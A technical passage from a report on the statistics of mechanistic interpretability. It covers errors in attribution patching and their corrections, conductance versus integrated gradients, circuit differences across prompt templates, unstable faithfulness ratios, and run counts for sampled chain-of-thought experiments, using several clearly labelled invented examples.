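Suppose the activation is a single number a, the score is M(a) = a², and patching changes a from 1 to 2. The score's true change is 4 − 1 = 3. The gradient of a² is 2a, which is 2 at a = 1, so attribution patching gives 2 × 1 = 2. This estimate is too low by 1 because it uses only the slope at the start, and the slope rises from 2 to 4 as a increases.

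A second-order term allows for the changing slope:

change ≈ gradient × d + ½ × second derivative × d²

Here d is the difference between the two activations. The second derivative of a² is 2 everywhere, so the formula gives 2 + ½ × 2 × 1 = 3, which is exact.

The error depends heavily on the size of the change. Moving a from 1 to 1.1 changes the score by 0.21, and the first-order estimate is 0.20, so the error is 5% of the true change instead of 33%. Consistent with this, Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as a head's output, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. In a later study of GPT-2 small, discussed below, the median error was 5% for heads and 42% for the residual stream.

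This error is a bias, so more prompts would not remove it.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that attribution patching ranks too low. Ranking an unimportant component too high does little harm because an exact test will expose the error, but nobody tests a component whose estimate is near zero. They found two common causes of these underestimates in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

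One source of error is saturated attention. An attention head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each position it can attend to, and the softmax function turns the match scores into attention weights between 0 and 1. A weight close to 0 or 1 hardly changes when the scores change slightly, so its gradient is almost zero. Suppose that patching one key lowers its match score, relative to the other keys, from 6 to −6. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, but the gradient at the original score predicts a fall of only 0.03, so the approximation misses nearly all of the shift in attention.

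One remedy recalculates the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key and uses gradients only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs of the model. On a factual prompt in Pythia-12B, it accounted for most of the improvement for attention components.

The second cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 1.00 on the output and an indirect effect of −0.90 through later layers, for a total of 0.10. If the approximation puts the indirect effect at −0.99, an error of 10%, the estimated total drops to 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To address this, GradDrop blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, which keeps that layer out of the cancellation, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes an extra backward pass for every layer. The paper highlights three neurons whose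 effects were badly underestimated. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so its low estimate must have another explanation, perhaps two indirect paths that cancel.

Using more prompts helps with cancellation, which tends to occur on some prompts and not others. More prompts help partly because Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates. The resulting score is useful for choosing what to test, but it doesn't estimate the average effect. A component with an effect of 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest would score 1, although its average effect is 0.

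### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that such fixes are incomplete because most of the error arises further downstream. They split the error into two parts:

true change − estimate = ½ d'Hd + remainder

Now d is a list of differences, one for each number in the activation. H is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives showing how each slope changes as each number changes. The term d'Hd is the curvature in the direction of the patch. For a single number, it equals the second derivative times d², or 2 in the example. If the curvature changes smoothly, the remainder shrinks with the cube of the size of d, faster than the first part.

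The Hessian accounts for everything between the component and the output. A correction could take less compute by using only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, which has a simple formula. Zhang and Wang tried this and got errors above 750%, much worse than with no correction. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it.

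The correction needs only the *Hessian-vector product* Hd, so there is no need to calculate the whole Hessian, which has 589,824 entries for an activation of 768 numbers. A second backward pass computes Hd by differentiating the dot product of the gradient and d. Taking the dot product of Hd with d then gives d'Hd. In their timings, this took just under three times as long as plain attribution patching.

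Zhang and Wang describe processing all components in one calculation and then reading off each component's share of the product. Each share also contains cross terms, which reflect interactions between components, so it matches the correction for patching that component alone only if the cross terms are small.

They compared the correction with earlier methods on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M:

| Method | Error for attention heads | Error for neurons (before the activation function) |
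|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 4.4% | 35.2% |
| AtP\* (both of the 2024 remedies) | 2.9% | 33.8% |
| GIM | 2.6% | 31.4% |
| Hessian-vector correction | 1.0% | 11.7% |

GIM changes how gradients pass through softmax to account for self-repair. The AtP\* figures come from a reimplementation because no official code exists. The AtP\* fix for attention cannot help much with neurons.

For neurons, a simpler way to reduce the error is to apply the gradient approximation just after the activation function rather than just before it. Patching at either point has exactly the same effect, but in Pythia-410M the approximation's median error, without any correction, was 35% before the activation function and 4% after it. Kramár and colleagues had already chosen the later point for this reason.

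### When the correction overshoots

The second-order term can also make an estimate worse. Suppose the score is ln(1 + a) and patching moves a from 0 to 3, so the true change is 1.39. The slope at the start is 1, which gives a first-order estimate of 3. The second derivative there is −1, so the correction is −4.5 and the corrected estimate is −1.5. The corrected estimate has the wrong sign and a larger error than the first-order estimate, because the curve bends sharply at the start and then straightens out.

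Splitting the patch into smaller steps solves this. With three steps of length 1, and the gradient and curvature recomputed for each, the corrected changes are 0.50, 0.38 and 0.28, which sum to 1.15. According to the theory, the upper bound on the error falls with the square of the number of steps.

*Integrated gradients*, the method described earlier for images, also works in steps but needs no second derivatives. For a single component, it multiplies d by the average gradient between the old and new activations. In the squared example, the average slope between 1 and 2 is 3, which is the exact answer. In the logarithm example, taking six steps and using the slope at the start of each gives 1.59. This takes as many backward passes as the three corrected steps and leaves an error of about the same size.

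Zhang and Wang tested these methods on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. The score was the log-probability of the right next token. They took the five heads with the largest exact effects and divided the average error on these by the range of the exact effects. Six of the combinations show the pattern:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
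|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – |

The one-step correction overshot for Pythia-410M on the name task, more than doubling the error. It reduced the error in the other 13 combinations of model and task, but by less than half in nine of them. The paper also reports reductions of 72% to 90% for attention heads. Those figures are for the median error across all heads, so they are weak evidence about the few heads that a researcher would put in a circuit.

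The methods in the last two columns of the table use equal numbers of backward passes. In the nine combinations where Zhang and Wang compared them, the five-step correction was significantly better in two and indistinguishable in seven. They omitted integrated gradients for the largest models because Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and running ten steps for each would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor.

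The errors on factual prompts are hard to explain by curvature alone. Both multi-step methods should approach the exact effect as the steps get smaller, but the errors are still between 32% and 64% after five steps. For Pythia-410M on the name task, going from 10 to 35 steps raised the error of integrated gradients from 17.3% to 18.5%. Something else probably contributes. For example, the gradients may estimate a different quantity from the one measured by the exact patch used as the reference.

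### Flagging unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang also use the curvature to warn of bad estimates. Their *reliability score* compares the second-order term with the estimate itself:

reliability score = |d'Hd| / (2 × |estimate|)

Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. In the squared example, the score is 2 / (2 × 2) = 0.5, which equals the error as a share of the estimate. In the logarithm example, the score is 9 / (2 × 3) = 1.5, but the error is only 0.54 of the estimate. A high score therefore indicates strong curvature, but it measures the error accurately only when the remainder is small.

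They propose a procedure in three steps:

1. Screen all components with attribution patching.
2. Flag those with a reliability score above a threshold, such as 0.3, and any whose estimate is exactly zero.
3. Correct the flagged estimates and keep the others.

On the name task in GPT-2 small, correcting only the components flagged at a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with a reported 28% of the computation. That figure appears to leave out the computation in step 2. The score contains d'Hd, so calculating it for every component already gives every one-step correction. Flagging therefore saves computation only if step 3 uses a more computationally intensive method, such as a correction in several steps or exact patching.

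The score catches most bad estimates but raises many false alarms. In a test on 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of them, including 89% of those with errors above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. These figures imply that about 3% of the unflagged estimates were also that far off. The score works much better for components with larger effects. Its ROC-AUC was only 0.70 overall, but rose above 0.97 outside the quarter of components with the smallest effects.

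For example, head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, which helps to detect the repeated name, had an average exact effect of 0.765 over 50 prompts, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, which would exclude it from a circuit of the top 26 heads. The reliability score was 1.32, and the correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. This second-order correction supplied 0.230 of the missing effect, less than the 0.361 that remained.

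The correction had little effect on most other heads. The rank correlation with exact patching was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after it, while the approximation found nine of the true top ten heads, up from eight. Zhang and Wang note that most of their tests change only one token. In a smaller test that swapped whole names, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, the correction still cut the average error by 54% in GPT-2 small and 59% in Pythia-410M.

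### Integrated gradients and conductance

Circuit searches rarely apply integrated gradients to one component at a time. EAP-IG moves the whole input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in steps, with one backward pass per step for all edges, so the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of edges. Moving all the activations together also changes what the scores measure, because each edge's score then includes some of its interactions with other edges.

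EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's activation by its average gradient over the steps. This gives every step equal weight, even if the activation barely moved in some of them. *Conductance* multiplies the gradient in each step by the change in that step, then adds up the products. Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an output that is the sum of two branches. The first branch behaves as follows:

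| Part of the path | Change in activation | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Middle third | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Last third | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Whole path | 1.67 (total) | 0.67 (average) | 0.67 (total) |

The first branch changes the output by 0.67, which is its conductance. Integrated gradients give 1.67 × 0.67 = 1.11, because they apply the gradient from the ends to the large movement in the middle as well. The second branch moves steadily by 3 with a gradient of 1/3, so both methods correctly give it 1. Integrated gradients therefore rank the two branches in the wrong order.

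Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks the branches of such a sum correctly. The proof does not extend to real circuits because later transformer layers combine their inputs nonlinearly. Patching the edges outside a circuit also moves the network off the path that either method used to compute its scores.

The better weighting may still explain why the circuits from CEAP, their conductance-based method, overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG in the resampling test described earlier. Both methods used 200 steps, so coarse steps probably did not cause the difference. But overlap alone is not evidence of accuracy, since a method that always chose the same edges would overlap perfectly. Wu and colleagues ruled out that extreme by checking that the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour, but only a comparison with exact patching could show whether CEAP's scores are closer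 to the true effects than EAP-IG's.

### Approximation error and variation between prompts

Méloux and colleagues compared exact edge effects in GPT-2 small with estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses a single gradient for each edge. The standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean for exact effects but often exceeded the mean for EAP estimates.

They conclude that the approximation adds noise. But the approximate scores generally had both a lower mean and a lower standard deviation than the exact ones, and the ratio of standard deviation to mean rose because the mean fell proportionally more. If the approximation had halved every effect, the ratio would have stayed the same. The size of the error must therefore differ between prompts, but the mean and standard deviation of the scores can't show how. The comparison also covers only plain EAP, so it does not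 show how much of the problem remains with EAP-IG.

Exact and approximate effects on the same prompts can separate the two sources. The exact row below repeats the ten invented effects of head H from the start of this report, and the approximate row is invented too:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
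| Exact | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Approximate | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Error | −1.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.9 | −1.9 | −0.60 | 0.71 |

As in GPT-2 small, the approximation lowers both the mean and the standard deviation but raises their ratio, from 0.73 to 1.27. The variation in the first row is a property of the network, so a better approximation would not change it. The last row shows the approximation error, whose mean of −0.60 is the bias. Its 95% confidence interval, from −1.11 to −0.09, excludes zero, so ten prompts are enough to detect the bias.

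The approximate scores alone give an interval of 0.04 to 0.76 for the average effect, which excludes the exact mean of 1.00. In the error row, prompts 1, 5, 9 and 10 account for 5.5 of the total error of 6.0, so a researcher looking for the cause could check whether attention is saturated on those four.

### Checking the ranking with exact patching

Nanda recommends patching the top-ranked components exactly, as do Kramár and colleagues. This removes components that ranked high by mistake and replaces biased estimates with exact ones. New prompts are best for this step, because some components rank high partly by chance on the original prompts.

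Exact tests of only the top-ranked components would miss important ones that the approximation ranked low, so the check also needs a random sample of the rest. For a 30-edge circuit in GPT-2 small, a researcher might test those 30 edges and 300 of the remaining 32,461. On 1,000 prompts, this takes 330,000 patched runs, while testing every edge would take more than 32 million. The researcher can use the sample to estimate the typical error among low-ranked edges and how often the ranking misses a large effect.

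If none of the 300 sampled edges has a large effect, the researcher can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the remaining edges do, but that could still be about 320 edges. Testing more of the edges with high reliability scores improves the chance of finding a missed one, but the researcher then needs to reweight the results to estimate how common such misses are.

Kramár and colleagues devised a test that covers more components per run. It patches the low-ranked components together in random subsets. For each component, it compares the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. It then checks whether the results rule out, at a stated level of confidence, that at least one of these components has an effect above a given size. The smallest size that can be ruled out is an upper limit on the effect of any component the ranking missed.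 The test assumes that effects roughly add up, so backup heads could distort it.

Guided-AP, a follow-up method that Zhang and Wang describe briefly, learns the systematic errors of attribution patching from a few exact measurements and corrects the remaining estimates for those errors.

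## Prompt templates and unstable ratios in subject-verb agreement

Averaging an edge's score over many prompts makes sense only if the model does the task in much the same way on each. Wu and colleagues tested this on the subject-verb agreement task. Their prompts come from 15 sentence frames, each with a singular and a plural version. One clean prompt is "The senators like to watch television shows and", and its corrupted version begins "The senator likes". They score the model's output as the total probability of verbs in the right form minus that of verbs in the wrong form.

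### Two groups of circuits for one task

Wu and colleagues used their conductance-based scores to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from different templates. They made the circuits large enough to come within 20% of the model's behaviour on average, then calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two clear groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while the overlap between the groups was close to zero.

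Exact figures are available for one pair of prompts with very different circuits, which have 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126. They therefore share 164 edges, a little over a fifth of each circuit. That is more than the about 17 edges that two random sets of these sizes would share, but a researcher who knew only one circuit would still miss most of the other.

Wu and colleagues have no principled way to predict which templates share a circuit. It may depend on the position of the noun that controls the verb. In six of the 15 frames, this noun is the last word of the prompt, as in "The teachers the parent", where the next word should be a verb for "parent". In the other nine it comes earlier, so an attention head has to carry the information forward. The pair with the index of 0.126 includes one prompt of each kind. Checking whether the two kinds of frame match the two groups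 would test this guess.

Circuits also differed between templates on the name task and on Greater-Than, and in a second model, Pythia-160M, but these cases are less clear-cut. On the name task in GPT-2 small, even circuits of 6,000 edges did not come within 20% of the model's behaviour. The Greater-Than "templates" differ only in the tens digit of the year, and the circuits for digits 1 to 9 change gradually instead of forming groups.

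The number of groups can also depend on the correlation cut-off the researcher chooses. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scored the edges of Gemma-2-2B on addition problems separately for each of 64 combinations of operand lengths. Linking combinations whose edge rankings correlated at 0.6 or higher gave about five groups, such as problems with operands of equal length. A cut-off of 0.4 gave a single group, and the number of groups approached 64 as the cut-off approached 1.

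Training a model to use fewer connections might force it to reuse one circuit for every template. Wu and colleagues tested this on small models trained on code, using a task about matching quotation marks. Reducing the nonzero parameters from 14.8 million to 0.9 million raised the average overlap between templates only from 0.306 to 0.342. Both values were below those of two ordinary dense models, 0.369 and 0.375. The overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a similar amount, so the sparser models may have been reusing the same parts regardless of task.

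### What an average over templates describes

Suppose that a task has two equally common templates and that a search keeps the two edges with the highest scores. All numbers are invented:

| Edge | Score on template 1 | Score on template 2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 (kept) | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.90 (kept) | 0 | 0.45 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 (kept) | 0.50 |
| D | 0 | 0.90 (kept) | 0.45 |
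| E | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 (kept) |
| F | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 (kept) |

The model relies most on components A and B for one template and on C and D for the other. The averaged circuit consists of E and F, which are in neither template's circuit. With enough prompts, a bootstrap would return E and F nearly every time, so the averaged circuit would look stable.

The result also depends on the mix of templates. If 80% of the prompts came from template 1, A and B would average 0.80 and 0.72, and the search would keep both. The researcher would then have a good account of how the model handles template 1 but none for template 2.

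### Why circuits from paraphrases overlapped more

When Méloux and colleagues repeated their circuit search on paraphrased prompts, the circuits had a mean overlap of 0.799, and 0.89 for GPT-2 small on the name task. Wu and colleagues cite that work as evidence that paraphrasing can produce dramatically different circuits, but those figures are hard to reconcile with that claim. At least three differences between the two studies could explain the discrepancy.

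The most obvious difference between the studies is that one compared circuits for single prompts and the other compared circuits averaged over a dataset. Single prompts give noisier scores, which would lower the overlap for every pair of prompts. Circuits from the same group of templates still overlapped substantially, so noise can't explain the split into two groups.

Averaging can also hide a real difference between templates. In the invented example, two datasets with the same mix of templates would both give E and F, for an overlap of 1, even though prompts from template 1 and template 2 have no edges in common. This could apply to the name task, for which Méloux and colleagues generated prompts from many templates.

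The two studies also differ in how they reword prompts. The verb templates change the grammar of the sentence, including which noun the verb must agree with, whereas a paraphrase should preserve the structure of the task and may leave most of the computation unchanged. Both studies varied the wording of the name task, but Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase their very simple verb prompts, so they have no paraphrasing result for the task that showed the two groups.

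The mix of templates and the kind of rewording are more plausible explanations than noise from single prompts. A researcher could separate these two explanations by finding one averaged circuit for each verb template and comparing the circuits. Wu and colleagues report that circuits within a template are highly similar in most cases, so the two groups would probably remain. If so, averaging hides the split only when it mixes templates.

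### Different circuits and different mechanisms

A low overlap doesn't show that the model computes the answer in two different ways, because several sets of edges can do the same job, as in the XOR network described earlier.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing how common the words in a prompt were. Each prompt contained a sequence of unrelated words followed by the start of the same sequence, and the model had to copy the next word. The team sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a mixed control condition. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

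Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the mean index was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them. The difference was statistically reliable in all five models, so a structural comparison alone would suggest that the models handle rare and common words differently.

The circuits nevertheless worked almost equally well across bands. The team started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others. Edges that carried out a computation specific to one band should have helped much less on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band.

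A test like this is convincing only if it can detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Patching confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and in the same analysis, their circuits differed in structure and function.

This result is compatible with the template finding, because the frequency experiments did not change the wording. The team repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement and again found different edges that transferred well, but these prompts all had the same structure. The method can still be applied to templates by running each template's circuit on every other template.

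Wu and colleagues provide such a test for the pair of prompts with an overlap of 0.126:

| Edges left unpatched | Score on "The senators like to watch television shows and" | Score on "The teachers the parent" |
|---|---|---|
| All (full model) | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| The prompt's own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| The other prompt's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

They emphasize the last figure, which they interpret as the borrowed circuit pushing the model in the wrong direction. A simpler explanation is that the circuit transmitted nothing useful. The test sets every edge outside the circuit to its value on the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", so a circuit that transmitted nothing would return that prompt's score. This score should be negative because the other form of the verb is correct for that prompt. The comparison does not include it, so −0.224 could mean a reversal or just a failure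 to transfer.

In the middle column, the circuit from "The teachers the parent" works fairly well on the senators prompt, despite the low overlap. One pair of prompts isn't enough to determine whether the two groups use different mechanisms, but it shows that transfer can succeed in one direction and fail in the other.

### Dividing by a small change

Faithfulness scores have a separate problem, which arises even within a single template. Wu and colleagues define the behaviour of a model or circuit as the change in its score between the corrupted and clean prompts. Faithfulness is then a ratio:

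faithfulness = circuit's change / model's change

A value of 1 is ideal. *Unfaithfulness* is the distance from 1, ignoring the sign. Two invented prompts show what can go wrong:

| | Model's change | Circuit's change | Ratio | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 3.50 | 0.05 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.41 | 0.41 | 2.22 | 0.05 |

The circuit misses the model's behaviour by 0.05 on both prompts. Its unfaithfulness is 2.50 on the first and 0.06 on the second, a 40-fold difference that comes entirely from the denominator. Averaging the ratio of the circuit's change to the model's change over the two prompts gives 2.22, which would suggest that the circuit has more than twice the model's effect. Dividing the circuit's mean change by the model's mean change instead gives 0.41 / 0.41 = 1.00, as if the circuit matched the model perfectly.

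Adding prompts does not make the average ratio reliable. If a third prompt has a model change of 0.001 and a circuit change of 0.051, the gap is again 0.05 but the ratio is 51. This raises the mean ratio to 18.5, while the ratio of the means rises only to 1.06. A larger dataset is more likely to contain such prompts. If the model's change can be arbitrarily close to zero, whether positive or negative, the average ratio may not converge to a finite value, and an ordinary standard error for it would be meaningless.

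Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of the means, which gives less weight to prompts on which the model barely responds. It also matches circuit searches, which average edge scores without first dividing by each prompt's change. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In the example, the ratio is 1.00 because the circuit overshoots by 0.05 on one prompt and undershoots by 0.05 on the other.

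The absolute gap avoids both problems. Dividing its mean of 0.05 by the mean change of 0.41 gives a typical error of 12%. Reporting the ratio of the means alongside the mean absolute gap would show that the circuit is right on average but slightly wrong on each prompt.

### Evidence that the denominator causes extreme scores

One of the verb prompts had an unfaithfulness of about 20 with a circuit of roughly 826 edges, although most prompts from its template had low values. Averaging over dissimilar prompts did not cause the high value, because Wu and colleagues had found this circuit from that prompt alone. Having too few edges did not cause it either, because the unfaithfulness was 0.267 with only 31 edges and reached about 80 at some larger sizes.

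The denominator must have been small. Each score is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the circuit's and model's scores can differ by at most 2. An unfaithfulness of 80 is therefore possible only if the denominator, the model's own change, is at most 2/80, or 0.025.

A prompt with a small denominator could also have a large gap. To check for this, Wu and colleagues compared prompts from the same template. Because scores for single prompts fluctuate as the circuit grows, they used each prompt's worst score at the chosen circuit size or any larger size tested. Prompts with smaller model changes tended to have higher unfaithfulness but smaller absolute gaps. If the circuits had been failing badly on those prompts, the absolute gaps should have been large too.

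The pattern mostly held across templates, tasks and circuit sizes in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, though many of the individual correlations were not statistically significant. On Greater-Than, the absolute gap rose with the model's change and then fell. The team therefore left out the top 30% of each template's range, which weakens the evidence about prompts with large changes. The omission matters less for the extreme ratios, which occur when the model's change is small.

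They also suggest why the ratio gets worse when the model responds weakly. A stronger response seems to come mainly from the most important edges, while the many minor edges contribute about the same amount as before. Suppose the edges in a circuit contribute 0.70 on one prompt and 0.05 on another, and the excluded edges contribute 0.10 on both. The circuit then misses 12.5% of the behaviour on the first prompt and 67% on the second.

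Wu and colleagues conclude that the variation is largely benign, which is reasonable if the goal is to measure how closely a circuit matches the model's output overall. But on prompts where the model barely changes its answer, the circuit may not explain even that small change.

### How evaluation choices shift faithfulness

The extreme ratios were already known. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-evaluated the name-task circuit of Wang and colleagues, which had an original faithfulness of 87%. They kept the circuit fixed and changed the test:

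| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Patch edges instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use resampled activations instead of means | Lower, though not significantly when patching edges |
| Patch at every token position, not just those that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the mean activation from more prompts | Higher |
| Use prompts that mention the repeated name first | Higher than when it comes second |
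| Average each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the averages | Substantially higher |

The test that best matched the original hypothesis patched edges at the specified positions, and its median score was well over 100%. Some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The effect of name order is a template effect, since the two kinds of prompt differ only in which name comes first.

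Miller and colleagues saw this spread as a defect of the circuit, which seemed to match the model on average because very high scores balanced very low ones. Small denominators better explain the most extreme scores, but they explain the rest of the spread poorly, because the middle half of the scores also covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. Near-zero denominators should be rare, since the full model favours the right name on more than 99% of these prompts, usually by a wide margin. Some of the variation probably reflects prompts that the circuit describes badly.

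The reference circuit can also depend on how the test replaces activations. Miller and colleagues examined a Tracr model that calculates the proportion of preceding characters that are the letter x. One edge carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with zero destroys that information, but resampling it from another input changes nothing, so the edge belongs to the circuit only when the test uses zeros. Earlier work had judged three search methods against this zero-based circuit, although the methods used or approximated resampling. When judged against the resampling-based circuit, the versions of all three methods that scored edges made no mistakes.

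Makou and colleagues found another large shift when they compared two tests of a circuit. The strict test keeps only the selected edges, while the looser one keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. In their largest model, the looser test raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. The looser test resembles patching whole heads outside a circuit, which gave lower scores than patching edges in the name-task study. The direction of the shift therefore depends on the circuit and the score, so researchers can't apply a standard correction.

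### Templates as the unit of sampling

Prompts from the same template resemble each other, so 1,000 prompts from ten templates contain less information than 1,000 prompts from 1,000 templates. If every template supplies the same number of prompts, the variance formula for repeated replacement draws also applies here, with templates taking the role of prompts and prompts taking the role of draws.

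The invented effects of head H had a variance of about 0.53. Suppose that 0.09 of this lies between templates and 0.44 within them. For 1,000 prompts from ten templates, the variance of the mean is then 0.09/10 + 0.44/1,000, or 0.0094, and its square root is the first standard error below:

| Templates | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.097 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.095 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.052 |

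As with repeated draws, the standard error should be calculated from averages, here one for each template. Treating the 1,000 prompts as independent would give a standard error of 0.023, less than a quarter of the correct value in the first row. Using a hundred times as many prompts barely reduces the error, while using four times as many templates nearly halves it.

This applies when the claim is about the task in general and the templates are a sample of the ways to express it. If the researcher claims only to describe the ten templates tested, differences between them are not a source of error. The researcher should state which claim they are making.

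Papers should also report effects separately for each template. In the earlier example, edge A scores 1.00 on one template and 0 on the other, so it matters for only one of them, but readers couldn't tell this from the average of 0.50. Listing the model's mean change for each template would also show which ratios have small denominators.

To test whether a circuit generalises, the researcher should find it on some templates and evaluate it on others. Holding out random prompts is not enough, because each has near-copies in the search data. Testing on only a few held-out templates also limits the conclusion. If a circuit passes on all of five randomly drawn templates, the researcher can be 95% confident only that it fails on at most 45% of such templates.

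Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. But in their own results, the verb templates in GPT-2 small fell into two groups, so the number of circuits may grow much more slowly than the number of templates. Researchers can also sample new templates to estimate how often a circuit fails on them, just as they already sample from an unlimited supply of prompts to estimate average effects.

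## Repeated trials when the model's output is sampled

The verb experiments scored the probabilities of the next token, which a network computes from the prompt without randomness. To generate text, a model draws one token at random from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draws favour the most probable tokens. One early draw can change the rest of the text, so the same intervention on the same prompt can succeed in one run and fail in another.

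Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of runs without an intervention and in 50% of runs with it. If a researcher runs each condition once, the two results will match half the time. The intervention will appear to do harm 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5) and to help 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5), so a single pair of runs provides almost no evidence about its effect.

### How many runs a difference needs

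With 100 runs per condition, the measured difference of 0.10 has a standard error of

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 100) = √0.0049 = 0.07

The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.24, so even 100 runs don't establish that the intervention did anything. *Power* is the probability that an experiment detects a real effect of a given size, and here it is only about 30%. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm, which takes

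n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 385 runs per condition

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 sets the power. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a general version for comparing two models, which also allows for variation between questions. Because the difference is squared, small effects need very large numbers of runs:

| Success rates | Difference | Runs per condition |
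|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.20 | 91 |
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.10 | 385 |
| 0.55 and 0.50 | 0.05 | 1,562 |
| 0.52 and 0.50 | 0.02 | 9,804 |

Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. With 100 runs per condition, a difference must be at least about 0.14 to be significant. If the true difference is 0.10, the significant results average about 0.18.

When the answer is a single token, Miller recommends reading its probability directly, which removes the sampling noise. Avoiding this noise is one advantage of the logit difference. Reading the probability directly doesn't work for a model that writes thousands of tokens before answering, because the probability of the answer depends on those tokens.

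### Measuring how much one sentence matters

Reasoning models write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, treated each sentence of this text as something to intervene on:

1. Cut the text just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times.
2. Cut it just after the sentence and let the model continue another 100 times.
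3. From the first set, keep the runs in which the model wrote something with a different meaning in place of the sentence.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Step 3 matters because the model often writes much the same sentence again, and those runs say little about what happens without it.

The main experiments used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. The team ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 competition maths problems and chose ten problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each chosen problem, they took one correct and one incorrect text, averaging 144 sentences. Covering every sentence in a text of that length takes about 14,400 continuations.

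Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, such as those that start with "Wait", changed the final answer more than sentences that carried out calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate answer, had ranked calculations highest. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was on course to answer 20, which is wrong, until it proposed in its thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal first. The success rate then rose sharply. Forcing an answer right after that sentence misses the change, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

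### Noise in the importance scores

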